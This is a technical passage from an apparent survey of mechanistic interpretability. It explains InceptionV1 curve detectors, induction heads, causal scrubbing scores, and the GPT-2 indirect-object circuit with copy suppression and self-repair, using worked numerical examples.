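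The third layer combines these edge detectors into line detectors, by placing them end to end, and into detectors for tiny curves, by placing them along a bend. The fourth layer, 3a, combines lines and tiny curves into the early curve detectors. These also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, a fault that Cammarata and colleagues call an *echo*. The detectors in 3b have no echoes. The negative weights from opposing early detectors probably explain the difference, since an opposing curve excites those detectors strongly and the matching ones only weakly.

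Rohin Shah, summarising the work in the *Alignment Newsletter*, writes that at each step in the sequence, the weights are positive along the tangent of the shape that the next layer builds. This rule does not cover the neurons' response to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues considered several explanations for that response, including wheel spokes, fur and a side effect of how the earlier layers detect edges, but favoured none.

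### Families of neurons

The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, too many to explain one at a time. The team reduced the work by grouping neurons into *families*. A family is a set of neurons in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as one kind of curve in different orientations. If we rotate the arch detector's grid a quarter turn clockwise, and turn each line with it, we get a detector for the right-hand side of a circle, so its weights need no separate explanation. Researchers call this symmetry *equivariance*. The line and edge detectors have it too, and Shah estimates that it reduces the work by a factor of about fifty in total.

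Grouping neurons into families simplifies the explanation but makes it less exact, because people drew up the families by judgement and the members are only approximate copies of each other. The explanation also deals mainly with large weights, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that there are many smaller ones whose role they don't understand. Each curve detector has 25 weights for every neuron in the layer before it, thousands in all, and many small weights can add up to more than a few large ones.

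*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) asks what justifies the choice of connections in InceptionV1's hand-drawn circuits, such as the car detector's, and how much of the neuron's original activity remains when only those connections are kept. Its method chooses the connections automatically and measures how much of that activity they preserve at each level of pruning.

The conference abstract *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* argues that explaining curves as combinations of lines is fundamentally incomplete because it leaves out inhibition. About half the weights in a typical deep network are negative. The criticism is fair when applied to the short explanation, "lines combine into curves", which would describe the arch detector just as well if the detector responded to every hatched texture. It is weaker against the full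 account of the curve detectors, which includes inhibition by opposing curves.

### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

Anyone who knows the rule should be able to write working weights without copying them. According to Shah, one member of the team tried this, setting the weights of a blank network without looking at the original. Olah's slides for *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* describe a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending with curve detectors.

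*Curve Circuits* then compares how the two networks respond to the same drawn curves. It reports that the artificial neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. But the artificial neurons did not handle colours and textures as the trained ones do.

The result shows that the stated rule is sufficient for detecting curves of this kind. Few circuit explanations have passed such a demanding test. Patching can confirm that a neuron carries information about curves, but "this neuron detects curves" is not detailed enough to turn into a program. The program needs a number for every weight, so the team had to specify every step from the pixels to the curve. In the terms of Machamer and colleagues, the team's account is a schema, and the team showed that it could fill in the details.

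The rebuilding shows that the rule is enough to detect curves, but not that the trained network works only by this rule, or even by this rule at all. Different weights can give the same results on every input tested, as the two versions of neuron Q did in the earlier toy network. The evidence that the trained curve detectors follow the rule comes from reading their weights. The trouble with colours and textures means that the trained weights also do something useful that the rule leaves out.

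Artificial neurons that closely match the trained ones on drawn curves might still not work in their place inside InceptionV1, because later layers depend on how the curve detectors respond to photographs, which are full of colour and texture.

Editing the trained network tests which parts it relies on. Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks from the dog-head circuit in *Zoom In* caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right, as the explanation of the circuit predicts. But removing a whole neuron is a coarser test than changing particular weights. Olah estimated at the time that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well.

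### The detectors that were missing

Cammarata and colleagues had noticed that the ten neurons did not cover all orientations evenly. There were two large gaps and some smaller ones, which they thought "double curve" neurons helped to fill. These neurons respond to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the gaps with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list:

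activations ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training keeps most of the f's at zero. Gorton's list had eight times as many features as there were neurons in the part of 3b that contains the curve detectors. Some of the features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves in the gaps between those detectors, where no single neuron responded.

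One double curve neuron split mainly into a detector for each of its two curves and another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the last was a fault of the method and trained two more autoencoders with stronger pressure to keep features at zero. The double curve feature became weaker and the two single curve features became stronger, which supports that suspicion. Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples, not a systematic survey. The examples still show that studying one neuron at a time had missed parts of the circuit, probably because of superposition. But Gorton identified the new features by their activations, which left unexplained how the weights build them.

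In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata (2026), question whether separate curve detectors are the right units to analyse. They replace single directions with blocks of directions and allow only a few blocks to be active at once. A block can represent a *manifold*, a smooth shape such as a loop. On artificial data with known shapes, their methods recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in each shape, against about 53 per cent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which broke the shapes into pieces. In InceptionV1, they found that the curve detectors all take their values from one continuous curve manifold.

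A simple case shows how ten detectors can share one loop. Let θ be the orientation of a curve, and suppose the network represents it by two numbers, x = cos θ and y = sin θ. As the curve turns, the point (x, y) moves around a circle. A neuron that prefers the orientation φ can compute

ReLU(x cos φ + y sin φ − 0.5) = ReLU(cos(θ − φ) − 0.5)

and it will be active whenever the curve is within 60 degrees of φ. Ten choices of φ give ten detectors, and an eleventh would fill a gap, but there are still only two numbers underneath. The manifold that Fel and colleagues found is more complicated. It has further components of the same kind, such as cos 2θ and sin 2θ, which repeat every 180 degrees. Any response with an echo contains a component like this.

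If they are right, the features that Gorton found are more points on the same loop, and the number of curve detectors depends partly on how finely one divides it. In that case, the family was a better unit of analysis than the neuron, and a full weight-level account would have to explain how the earlier layers produce the loop. The block method, like the sparse autoencoder, starts from activations and does not explain this.

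There is also some evidence that the sequence from edges to curves occurs outside InceptionV1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a circuit in a vision transformer, which processes images with attention heads and MLP layers. In this circuit, colour-contrast features combine into a line detector, lines combine into a curve detector, and lines and curves combine into a detector for more complex curves. The order is much the same as in InceptionV1, although the architecture is very different.

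In a transformer, however, attention changes the connections between positions with every image, so researchers can't simply display a 5 × 5 grid of weights between two features. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) avoids this problem by using cross-layer transcoders, which are trained to stand in for a network's MLP layers. It extracts a graph of visual concepts from the transcoders' weights, which stay the same for every image. These weights explain the original network only as far as the transcoders compute the same way it does.

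## Induction heads: a simple account that had to be corrected

Attention connects positions differently for each text, but the weights that determine those connections stay the same. Elhage and colleagues found a way to read these weights in transformers with one or two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. Their best-known result, which they checked against the weights, is a short explanation of the *induction head*, a head that continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. When another team tested a version of this explanation on a different small model, it accounted for about a third of what the heads contributed.

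### Two products of matrices

Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i. If we leave out biases and the rescaling of the stream, as Elhage and colleagues do, an attention head computes a score for position i and each position j that isn't later than i:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

It exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, which gives shares that add up to one. Then it adds this to the stream:

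output at i = sum over j of share(i, j) × (W_O W_V) xⱼ

The query, key, value and output matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, affect a head's behavior only through two products. The *query–key product*, W_QᵀW_K, determines where the head attends, and the *output–value product*, W_O W_V, determines what it copies from there. Two heads with different matrices but the same two products therefore behave identically.

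In a model with a single layer, each xⱼ is just the embedding of a token, the list of numbers that represents it, so researchers can multiply both products by the matrices that translate tokens into the stream and back. This gives two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The first shows how strongly each token attends to every other token. The second shows how much attending to a token raises the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

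The tables predict some of the model's mistakes that a label based on where a head usually attends would not. Suppose a head helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At "in" and at "at", it attends back to "keep" and raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". But what it copies depends only on "keep", not on the current word, so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the trained weights.

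They compare this understanding to that of someone looking at the weights of a giant linear regression. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but there are far too many weights for anyone to keep in mind.

### From "Durs" to "ley"

The main example for two layers is the first paragraph of the first *Harry Potter* book, which is about the Dursley family. The tokenizer splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "Durs" appears again, the model should predict "ley". A head that matches the current token with earlier copies of itself would attend to the first "urs" and wrongly copy "urs". It needs to attend to the next position, "ley". An induction head can do this because a *previous-token head* in the first layer has already recorded at each position which token came before it.

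A toy version shows the multiplications. Suppose these are the only three tokens and the stream has six entries. The first three record the token at that position, and the last three start at zero. The previous-token head's output–value product copies the first three entries of the previous position into the last three entries of the current one. The induction head's query–key product then compares the first three entries at the current position with the last three at every position, and gives a score of 5 for a match. Here is what happens at the final token of "D urs ley D urs":

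| Position | Token | First three entries | Last three entries | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | urs | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 3 | ley | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 97.4% |
| 4 | D | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 5 | urs | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.7% |

Exponentiating turns the score of 5 into about 148 and each 0 into 1, so position 3 gets about 148/152 of the attention. The induction head's output–value product copies the first three entries from that position. The score of "ley" rises by about 0.97, and the scores of the other two tokens rise by about 0.01 each.

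The same rule works for any tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested this on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help with such sequences, but the heads still attended to the right places.

When one head reads what an earlier head has written, this is called *composition*. The later head can use the result in its queries or keys, which changes where it attends, or in its values, which changes what it copies. In the toy version, the previous-token head writes only to the last three entries. The induction head takes its keys from those entries and its queries and values from the first three, so the only composition is key-composition.

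Elhage and colleagues measured composition between two heads in a trained model by multiplying the heads' matrices and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the original matrices. The model seemed to have only key-composition, and only with a single previous-token head. They later found a programming error in this measurement. The corrected version still shows strong key-composition with the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit is more complicated than the simple account.

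### Reading copying from the weights

If a head copies, attending to a token should raise that same token's score. Elhage and colleagues looked for this using the *eigenvalues* of the second table. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the table turns into a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple.

With a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) makes each token raise its own score by 2 and the other's by 1. Its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) makes each token raise only the other's score, and its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. Copying is therefore associated with positive eigenvalues, while a random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model mostly copy.

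Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but don't prove it. The matrix with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the second token lowers its own score by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases, but use the measure because it agreed with what they saw when they inspected the tables.

Their explanation of induction heads predicts that two matrix products will have mostly positive eigenvalues. The output–value product should have them because it copies tokens, and the query–key product, once multiplied through the previous-token head, should have them because it matches each token with itself. All the induction heads in the two-layer model scored extremely high on both. The test isn't circular, even though they first noticed these heads for their strong composition, because strong composition could have been negative.

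There was a weight-level account of this model, or at least the outline of one, but it did not carry over easily to larger models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers, many of them with MLP layers, which make the weights much more complicated to analyse. They therefore defined induction heads by behaviour. A head counts as one, whatever its weights, if on repeated random tokens it makes the token that followed the current one last time more likely.

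Olsson and colleagues argue that these heads are responsible for much of *in-context learning*, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They suggest that some heads match tokens that are only similar, such as the same word in two languages, and show examples, including translation. But they could not prove from the weights that the heads work this way in general, and they describe their evidence for large models as mostly correlational.

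### Turning an explanation into a test

Neither the eigenvalues nor the random tokens show how much of an induction head's effect the simple account explains, because a head can copy and match exactly as described and also use information the account doesn't mention. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a way to measure how much such an account explains.

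*Causal scrubbing* turns a hypothesis into a list of activations that researchers should be able to replace without harming the network's performance if the hypothesis is right. If an activation doesn't matter under the hypothesis, they can replace it with its value on any other input. If it represents some property of the input, the other input must share that property. They make as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all at once, and measure how much worse the network performs.

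The earlier toy network, with neurons P, Q and R, outputs "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. The hypothesis is that P counts the inputs that are on, Q detects when both are on, and R doesn't matter. On the input (0, 1), we may then give P the value it has on (1, 0), Q the value it has on any input except (1, 1), and R any value it ever takes. The network still gets every case right. If the hypothesis is instead that only P matters, we may also replace Q freely. Then on (1, 1), Q will be 0 three times out of four, and the network will wrongly answer "yes" those times.

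In a deeper network, researchers repeat this backwards from the output. An important activation depends on earlier ones, and the hypothesis allows researchers to replace some of those too. Redwood Research prefers values from other inputs to zeros or averages because the rest of the network normally receives such values. The replacement removes the activation's connection to the current input.

Like patching, the method can't distinguish the two versions of neuron Q, because their activations are the same on every input in the dataset. Redwood Research notes that the method similarly can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data.

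### The simple account recovers 35 per cent

The team applied causal scrubbing to a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. They used attention patterns to identify two induction heads and a previous-token head. They measured the model's *loss*, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct next token, on ordinary web text. They included only predictions that follow a chosen set of tokens after which induction tends to help.

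The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160. When the team replaced the output of both induction heads with their output on an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. They scored each hypothesis by the percentage of this 0.053 increase that it recovered. A score of 0 per cent means the loss is as high as when both heads' outputs are replaced, and 100 per cent means it is as low as the original model's.

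The simple account makes a claim about each of the induction head's three inputs. Its query comes only from the current token's embedding. Its key comes only from the previous-token head, which reads only the previous token. Its value comes only from the embedding of the token it attends to. The team tested each claim alone and then all three together, and did the same for four refinements:

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
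|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Simplify three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

A score of 35 per cent means a loss of about 0.194, much closer to the scrambled model's loss than to the original's. The claim about values was nearly right, and the claim about queries was the least accurate. The result did not surprise the team. When they described the experiment to some of the people who wrote *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and asked them to guess the score, the guesses were roughly right. Researchers who knew the subject well already considered the simple account a simplification, but the diagram did not show this.

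The first refinement accounts for the other first-layer heads. Many of them attend largely to their own position, so they add a predictable transformation of the current token to the residual stream. The induction heads can learn to read this in addition to the token's embedding. The team let all the first-layer heads contribute, but took their attention shares from an unrelated text so that only their typical behavior could help.

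The second lets queries and keys use the last three tokens. An induction head could then respond more strongly when both "D" and "urs" match than when only "urs" does. This agrees with the corrected measurement by Elhage and colleagues, in which some induction heads also read from a head that attends several tokens back.

The third came from looking at what individual heads do. Three of the first-layer heads often attend to every copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for instance, one of them attends to each earlier "Democratic". Attention shares from an unrelated text would direct such a head to the wrong positions, because the copies there are in different places. The team therefore stopped replacing anything in these three heads or in the previous-token head when computing queries and keys, and the score rose to 91 per cent.

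But the team wasn't satisfied with this hypothesis, because it says little about what the four heads do. A hypothesis that everything in the network matters would score 100 per cent and explain nothing. The fourth refinement makes a definite claim about the three heads. In the first layer, every copy of a token has the same embedding, so a head that attends to all the copies writes the same thing as a head that attends only to its own position. The team assumed that the heads always attend only to their own position when forming queries, and allowed any remaining difference to come from another text. They also went back to the stricter treatment of keys from the second refinement. The score dropped to 86 per cent, but this result is more informative because the hypothesis allows many more replacements and could fail in many more ways.

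Much of the remaining error came from the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the curly apostrophe takes up two tokens, the head attends from "ve" back to "I". The team wrote a crude rule to identify positions where the head behaves unusually, and swapped its attention only between positions of the same type. This raised the total to 89 per cent.

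The refined hypotheses still mostly describe where information travels. They specify which heads and positions supply the queries, keys and values, but don't derive from the weights what the induction heads do with the extra information. In that respect they are less complete than the simple account they corrected, in which Elhage and colleagues explained how the matrices perform the matching along one path. Causal scrubbing showed that this path carries only part of the effect.

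*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), a later study from Redwood Research, suggests that even the corrected account was incomplete. It tested similar hypotheses on a two-layer model of the same design, but used a stricter measure that averages the size of the error on each token, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel out. If a hypothesis makes the loss 0.2 too high on one token and 0.2 too low on another, comparing average losses shows no error, while this measure gives 0.2. The study also included all tokens, not only those where induction tends to help.

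By this measure the simple account explained 28 per cent. Adding the other first-layer heads brought it to 49 per cent, and using the last three tokens brought it to 55 per cent. The researchers then looked at individual words where the explanation failed, and concluded that one of the two heads does more than induction. It also attends to earlier tokens that are generally likely to be repeated, such as an unusual surname, whatever came before them. Allowing for this behaviour, which they call *parroting*, raised the score to 73.5 per cent.

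### A model that checks brackets

Causal scrubbing gave a better first result on a model trained for a single, well-defined task. The team had trained a three-layer transformer, with two heads and an MLP in each layer, to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It classified random strings with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

They believed it works roughly as follows. Let pᵢ be the share of opening brackets among the brackets from position i to the end. A string is balanced if p₁ is exactly 0.5 and no pᵢ is above 0.5. For example, "())(" has two brackets of each kind, so p₁ is 0.5, but the last bracket on its own gives p₄ = 1, which makes the string unbalanced.

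For one step, the team had something close to a weight-level account. At an opening bracket, one of the first-layer heads attends roughly equally to its own position and all the later ones. Its output–value product turns an opening bracket into a vector v, and a closing bracket into a vector that points almost exactly the other way. If we treat the second vector as −v, the head writes

pᵢ v + (1 − pᵢ)(−v) = (2pᵢ − 1) v

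It writes 0.5v if three quarters of the brackets from there on are opening ones, and nothing if half are. The team believed that MLP layers then use this number to carry out the two tests, but did not work out which neurons do so.

Their high-level hypothesis was that two later heads indicate whether the string has equally many opening and closing brackets, and a third indicates whether any pᵢ is too high. This hypothesis scored 88 per cent. The score rose to 93 per cent when they added that the first two heads also detect whether the string begins with an opening bracket. Redwood Research then made the hypothesis more detailed by specifying where these heads get their information, and the score fell to 72 per cent.

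Even 72 per cent overstates how well the explanation does. The team later pointed out that the loss in this last test, 1.22, is worse than that of a constant guess. About 26 per cent of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignores the brackets and always gives a 26 per cent chance of "balanced" has a loss of 0.57. The percentages look high because the team set 0 per cent at a loss of 4.30, the model's loss when the correct answers are shuffled at random. That loss is so high because the model is extremely confident even when its answers are wrong. If we set 0 per cent at the loss of the constant guess instead, the high-level hypotheses score about 9 and 48 per cent, and the detailed one about −113 per cent.

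The team still considers the detailed hypothesis meaningful, with some reason. The scrubbed model gives the right answer for 82 per cent of the strings, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right for 74 per cent. Its loss is high mainly because it remains very confident when it is wrong, and the team expects that reducing its confidence alone would bring the loss well below that of the constant guess. But the original model is nearly perfect, so a gain of eight percentage points over a constant answer leaves much of its performance unexplained.

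The score can also be high for bad reasons. The 88 per cent hypothesis left out the check on the first bracket, and the team could not have detected this from the score, because the incomplete test and the correct one nearly always agree. In another experiment, the team made a hypothesis more specific by splitting the input to a head into parts and taking each part from a different string. This should have lowered the score, but it rose from 77 to 84 per cent, probably because mixing parts from several strings diluted misleading signals that any one string would have carried. The team did not count this as an improvement. They suggest letting an opponent choose the most damaging replacements that a hypothesis allows.

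A developer of causal scrubbing later commented that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the percentages. They also wrote that the low scores were part of why the team gave up interpretability research, since it no longer expected faithful explanations of networks beyond toy models. Another researcher replied that explanations of very small networks had often done well on the same kind of test. These are opinions, but they fit the results. The score is useful for comparing two hypotheses about one model, but it doesn't establish how good an explanation has to be. The first commenter proposed judging an explanation by how useful it is, such as whether it helps someone find inputs that fool the model.

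### How induction heads form, and how they share the work

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form suddenly. In their models, this happened early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and most of the improvement in in-context learning came at the same time. An obvious explanation for the suddenness is that the previous-token head and the induction head are useless without each other.

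Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied this in a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. Each input had two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a picture of one of the two characters again, which the network had to label. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the network couldn't memorise them and had to look back at the labels earlier in the input. For a long time it guessed between the two labels, and then its loss fell sharply as induction heads formed.

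To find out what caused the delay, they trained the network again while holding some of its activations at the values a finished circuit would produce. The sudden drop seems to depend on three parts that must all develop: copying information from the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label to the output. Earlier work had mostly overlooked the last part because researchers assumed it was easy to learn.

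A simplified version of Singh and colleagues' mathematical model shows why three parts can cause a sudden change. Suppose the network has to make a × b × c equal 1, and all three numbers start at 0.1. With the loss ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent increases a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc) × bc, which is about 0.01 at the start. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as large. Learning is therefore slow while all three numbers are small, and speeds up as they grow. When Singh and colleagues supplied the previous-token part and one of the other two, the remaining part developed much more smoothly.

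This also explained what made the heads form later. The matching part took longer to develop when there were more kinds of character to tell apart, and the copying part took longer when there were more possible labels.

The trained network had several induction heads where one would have been enough. Singh and colleagues found that it got about 98 per cent of cases right both when they removed the strongest head and when they kept only that head in the second layer. Removing any one of the others made almost no difference, which could easily have led them to conclude that those heads did nothing. Several previous-token heads also shared their job, and each could supply more than one induction head. A network with only one working head in the second layer still learned the task, but more slowly.

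These induction heads were also wired differently. Some of the information they copied came from first-layer heads, a form of value-composition that Elhage and colleagues had found to matter little in their own two-layer model. Heads that do the same job in two small networks can therefore get their inputs along different paths.

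## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: from a diagram of heads to directions in their weights

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP, so its induction heads are much harder to study than those of a two-layer model. Some of them also belong to a circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task that isn't part of the simple account of induction. Wang and colleagues described this circuit in 2022 as an arrangement of 26 heads, mostly by saying what each head does. Later researchers corrected some of these descriptions and found a few of the directions in the weights through which the heads affect each other.

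### What the 26 heads do

In the example, "Mary" is the indirect object and "John" is the subject. Wang and colleagues put random names into 15 sentence templates and compared the two names' *logits*, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

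A simple rule gives the right answer: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. By path patching backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues found seven classes of heads that seem to carry out this rule:

| Class | Position where it acts | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | First "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
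| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Write the position of the first "John" |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | Write the same position by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Final "to" | Second "John" | Pass the position on, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
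| Backup name movers | Final "to" | Varies | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

An ordinary induction head at the second "John" would make "went" more likely. In this circuit, the later heads use the induction heads' output mainly as a signal of where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues checked this by patching in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads from other sentences. Patches that changed the position of the repeated name did at least 88 per cent as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while patches that changed the name but kept its position did less than 8 per cent as much.

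They also checked the weights in one way. They took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by a name mover's output–value matrix, and converted the result into token scores. For all three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They did not have time to do similar checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads.

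The circuit did better on faithfulness and minimality than on completeness. Its average logit difference was within 0.46 of the whole model's, so it reproduced 87 per cent of the model's performance. It passed the minimality test because every head contributed at least 1 per cent once suitable other heads were removed. In the completeness tests, removing random heads or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model left only small gaps between them, but a search for the most damaging removals found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full logit difference. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1 of the model, so it was more faithful than the full circuit, but it did clearly worse when random heads were removed.

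If the model relies on detecting duplicate names, as the explanation claims, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

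### Why two heads lower the right answer

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, both counted from zero), on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general role. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love", and suppressing it leaves more probability for "war". In the sentence about the drink, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the head lowers the logit of the right answer.

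Much of the evidence comes from the weights. McDougall and colleagues computed how the head changes every token's logit when it attends to a given token. For 84.7 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also computed which token the head would attend to most if the model were already predicting a given token, and for 95.7 per cent of tokens it was that same token. This match was much weaker when they replaced the prediction with the token's ordinary representation. That counts against the possibility that the head simply matches vectors that are similar because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output.

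To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from ablating the head's whole direct effect on the output. The first change was 23.1 per cent as large as the second, so by this measure copy suppression explains 76.9 per cent of the head's direct effect.

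The test behind the 76.9 per cent figure used the model's actual predictions on each text to choose which words the head could act on, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the head they derived from its weights. They recovered less with a stricter version, which kept only the part of the head's query that lies along the directions of the predicted tokens. They also don't explain what determines how strongly the head suppresses a word. Still, copy suppression describes most of the head's effect on ordinary text, whereas the earlier label, "negative name mover", described what it does in 15 sentence templates.

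### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads compensated. Researchers call this *self-repair*. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Later parts of the network have then made up for the other 0.3, so ablation alone underestimates the head's direct contribution.

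Copy suppression explains part of this. Once the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they stop lowering its logit. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads. The backup heads instead attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and more when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues multiplied the weights of a name mover and a backup head and found the expected negative effect on attention. But removing the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary" made little difference to most backup heads. Some other part of that output, which McDougall and colleagues did not identify, must control them.

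Self-repair also occurs outside this task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. Later layers often compensated, but only partly, and by amounts that varied widely from word to word. Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in the Pythia models, which were trained without it.

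Some of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup part. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct logit is 15, the ablated head supplied 0.5 of it, and the rescaling increases everything else by 2 per cent. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, so it falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair. They trace another share to a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier parts have written, and cancel less of it after the ablation. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

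### How the test affects the score

The 87 per cent faithfulness score also depends on how Wang and colleagues performed the ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test in several ways. The circuit specifies which heads affect which others at which positions, but the original test ablated whole heads. Ablating every connection outside the circuit instead raised the typical score well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit gave the correct name a larger lead over the wrong one than the whole model did. Replacing activations with values from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every position, instead of sparing the positions named in the circuit, also lowered the score. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit scored the wrong name above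 the correct one.

The circuit's score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before calculating the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 per cent. If we calculate the percentage for each sentence first, we get 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, which gave the lower figure on their data too. On single sentences the circuit often did much better or worse than the model, so part of its good average comes from errors that cancel out.

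Miller and colleagues do not conclude that one of these tests is always right. Replacing activations with averages, as Wang and colleagues did, keeps the information that the next word should be a name, while replacing them with zeros removes it. Explaining how the model predicts a name at all therefore requires a different ablation from explaining how it selects one of two names. But a circuit that specifies connections should be tested on its connections, and this circuit's score of over 100 per cent on that test is hard to count as success.

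### What a singular vector is

Ablation and patching treat each head as a single unit. To find out what one head passes to another, several researchers have used the *singular value decomposition*, which writes any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the input lies along the direction v, multiplies that amount by the number σ, and writes the result along the direction u. The directions u and v are *singular vectors*, and σ is a *singular value*. The v directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the u directions.

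For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is the sum of two pieces. One has a singular value of 3 and rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), so it responds only to the sum of the input's two entries. The other has a singular value of 1 and rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), so it responds only to their difference. The whole matrix turns the input (1, 0) into (2, 1) and the input (0, 1) into (1, 2). If we set the singular value of 1 to zero, both inputs give (1.5, 1.5). We can then no longer tell from the output which entry was larger, but the matrix's response to their sum is unchanged.

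In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 entries at each token position, but each head's query, key and value vectors have only 64. Ignoring biases, a head's query–key and output–value products can therefore each be written as a sum of at most 64 rank-one matrices.

### A signal with one dimension

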